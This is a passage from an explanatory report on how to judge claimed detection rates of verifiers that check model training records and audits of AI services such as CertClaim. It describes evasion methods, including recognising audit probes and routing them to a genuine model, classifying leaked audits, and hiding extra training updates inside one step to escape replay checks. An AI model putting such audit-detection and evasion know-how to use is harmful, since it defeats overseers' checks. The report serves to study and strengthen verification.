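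The approach has an advantage over a list of attacks because its argument applies to any forgery that fits the assumptions. But the argument is about the information in the record, which the verifier measures only approximately. Chang and colleagues leave a strict security proof of the implementation and the application to large language models to future work.

The method would also need changes before a regulator could use it to check a training limit. Picking the best of several records makes sense in a dispute over ownership, but a regulator usually receives one record and has to decide whether to accept it. The method would pick a lone record even if it were forged.

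### When the attacker knows the check

The four attacks in that test came from earlier papers, so none was designed to defeat the new verifier. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the check works and designs the attack around it, can lower a high detection rate considerably.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured such a drop in *CertClaim*. Their system helps customers check whether a coding service uses the model it advertises. Customers cannot see the weights, so an auditor gives the service programming tasks and separate probe questions, then statistically compares its responses with those of the genuine model.

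Two of the substitutes were close relatives of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. One had its weights rounded to 4 bits, and the other had been edited in a way that barely changed its behaviour. CertClaim initially detected both in every audit. Lu and colleagues then simulated a provider that recognised half of the probe questions and passed them to the genuine model. Detection fell to 15 per cent for the rounded model and 10 per cent for the edited one. CertClaim still detected the less similar substitutes, including a smaller Qwen model, every time. Lu and colleagues say that the two close relatives escape only if the provider recognises most of the probes, but in this test recognising half was enough for them to escape most audits.

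Another test checked whether a provider could recognise audits by their programming tasks. After seeing ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier identified at least 99.6 per cent of the audits that used artificial tasks. When the tasks came from real software projects, it identified at most 1.1 per cent. An auditor can therefore make audits harder to recognise by taking tasks from the same projects as the service's ordinary traffic.

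Knowing how a check works helps an attacker more against some checks than others. Someone who knows how SHA-256 works still cannot find another set of base weights with the published hash, because the hash function's security does not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. With sampled replay, an attacker who knows the tolerance can design changes to stay within it, as in OVIG's adaptive test.

CertClaim also shows why a detection rate means little without a false rejection rate. A provider may legitimately change a model's settings, such as by switching off its reasoning mode. Lu and colleagues tested six earlier methods on honest providers, and each method made false accusations under at least one permitted setting. Three of them rejected every audit of a service with reasoning switched off. They would also have rejected any substitute model running with that setting, but without distinguishing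 it from the honest one.

CertClaim provably accuses an honest provider at most 5 per cent of the time. For each permitted setting, the auditor has results from the genuine model. The program mixes these with the audit results, randomly divides the mixture into two groups 1,999 times, and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much as the original two. If the provider is honest, the original division is one of 2,000 equally likely ones, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of being among the most extreme 5 per cent. CertClaim accuses the provider only if the results are this unusual under every permitted setting, after a correction for using several kinds of evidence.

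The guarantee holds only if the provider uses the same listed setting throughout the audit. The auditor cannot use it to estimate how many dishonest providers the audit will catch.

### When tests do count as evidence

Developers can fairly reply that much useful software has no security proof. If a verifier withstands a wide range of attacks, that is some evidence that it is secure, provided that a worse verifier would probably have failed the same test.

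Suppose a verifier is either broad, catching 99 per cent of new attack classes, or narrow, catching half of them. An independent team designs five classes that the developers have not seen, and the verifier catches all five. A broad verifier would do this 95 per cent of the time and a narrow one 3 per cent, so the result is about 30 times as likely if the verifier is broad. If the developers had instead picked five classes that they knew their verifier could catch, either type would have caught all five, and the result would not help show which type it was.

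By the same reasoning, Fernandez's 1,800 trials are no evidence that the verifier checks event numbers, since it would have scored 1,800 with or without that check. The separate experiment with repeated submissions is good evidence that it does, because a verifier without the check failed 999 times.

A test is more convincing if it includes different kinds of attacks, if people outside the development team designed them, and if the developers did not see them before finishing the verifier. For example, testing Wanger's detectors against rotation revealed a weakness that any number of further trials with noise would have missed.

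Such tests still do not put an upper limit on the miss rate. The ratio of 30 to 1 compares two hypothetical verifiers and depends on the five classes being typical of what attackers will try. Once the results are public, attackers can also concentrate on attacks the tests left out.

### How to judge a report

Someone reading a report of a high detection rate can work through seven questions, roughly in this order.

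1. Which requirement did each attack break? Hundreds of trials may all concern the same one, while another has no test at all.
2. Which check rejected the attack? Developers can show this by switching off one check at a time and repeating the test, as Fernandez did for event numbers.
3. What does that check assume? Examples are an authentic hash from the publisher, a private key that nobody has stolen, and a random draw that the trainer cannot predict or influence.
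4. How strong was the attack? Large changes are easy to detect if the check has a tolerance, so the test should include the smallest change that would still benefit the attacker. A fixed limit needs tests just inside and just outside it. Fernandez's verifier, for instance, accepted records from clocks that were off by 299 seconds and rejected those that were off by 301.
5. Did the attacker know the check and adapt to it?
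6. How many honest runs did the verifier reject, and how varied were they? All 200 of Fernandez's untampered records passed, but their clocks were correct. The clock experiment shows that an honest user whose clock is 301 seconds off would have every record rejected.
7. Who chose the attacks, and had they already seen how the verifier dealt with them?

The answers to the first three questions show whether a guarantee extends the result to untested attacks. If one does, the trials mainly need to show that the program works as intended. Otherwise, the detection rate is only as good as the selection of attacks tested, and the remaining questions matter more.

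### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a verifier for runs like the one in the worked example. It reports that the verifier rejected all 1,000 tampered runs, 200 for each of five attack vectors, and accepted all 100 honest runs. According to the technical description, the verifier compares the hashes of the base weights, checks that the final step number is at most 1,000, and replays a random 5 per cent of the steps.

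The 1,000 rejections would limit the miss rate to 0.3 per cent if they were independent trials, but only to 45 per cent if they counted as five observations. Looking at the vectors separately is more useful than either figure.

| Vector | Requirement broken | Check responsible | Untested attacks that the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different base model | published base weights | hash comparison | every change to the hashed bytes |
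| Noise in the first tensor | published base weights | hash comparison | changes to other tensors, if the program hashes them all |
| 1,200 steps, all recorded | at most 1,000 steps | final step number | every record that shows more than 1,000 steps |
| 200 of 1,200 steps deleted after the trainer published the last hash | at most 1,000 steps | hash chain | every change to the record after publication |
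| 200 extra updates hidden inside one recorded step | at most 1,000 steps | replay | only cases where the verifier replays the false step |

The detection rate for the last vector is suspicious. A verifier that replays 5 per cent of the steps should catch a single false step in about 10 of 200 trials. It could have caught all 200 only if the company made it replay the false step each time. That is a reasonable way to test whether replay exposes the fraud, but the detection rate in actual use would be 5 per cent.

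The attack was also crude. Two hundred extra updates usually change the weights far more than rounding does, so the company can learn little about the tolerance from this test. It would learn more by testing against an attacker who knew the tolerance and spread the extra training thinly over many steps.

If the honest runs were independent, 100 acceptances would limit the false rejection rate to about 3 per cent. But if the company ran them all on the same type of chip that the verifier uses, the verifier would have encountered hardly any rounding differences, and a customer with other hardware might see many more rejections.

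The company also chose all five attack vectors itself, and none of them starts from an adapter that the trainer has already trained. A verifier that never examined the starting adapter would have received the same perfect score, but it would also accept a model trained for 5,000 undeclared steps. Nothing in the technical description suggests that this verifier examines the starting adapter.

A careful buyer could conclude that the verifier rejects any altered base model if the published hash is authentic and the program hashes every tensor. It also rejects any record that shows more than 1,000 steps. If the trainer hides extra updates inside one step, the verifier will detect them about one time in 20. Before relying on the verifier to check a training limit, the buyer should ask the company to alter each of the 300 tensors once, submit a run of exactly 1,001 steps, and submit another run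 that begins with a trained adapter.
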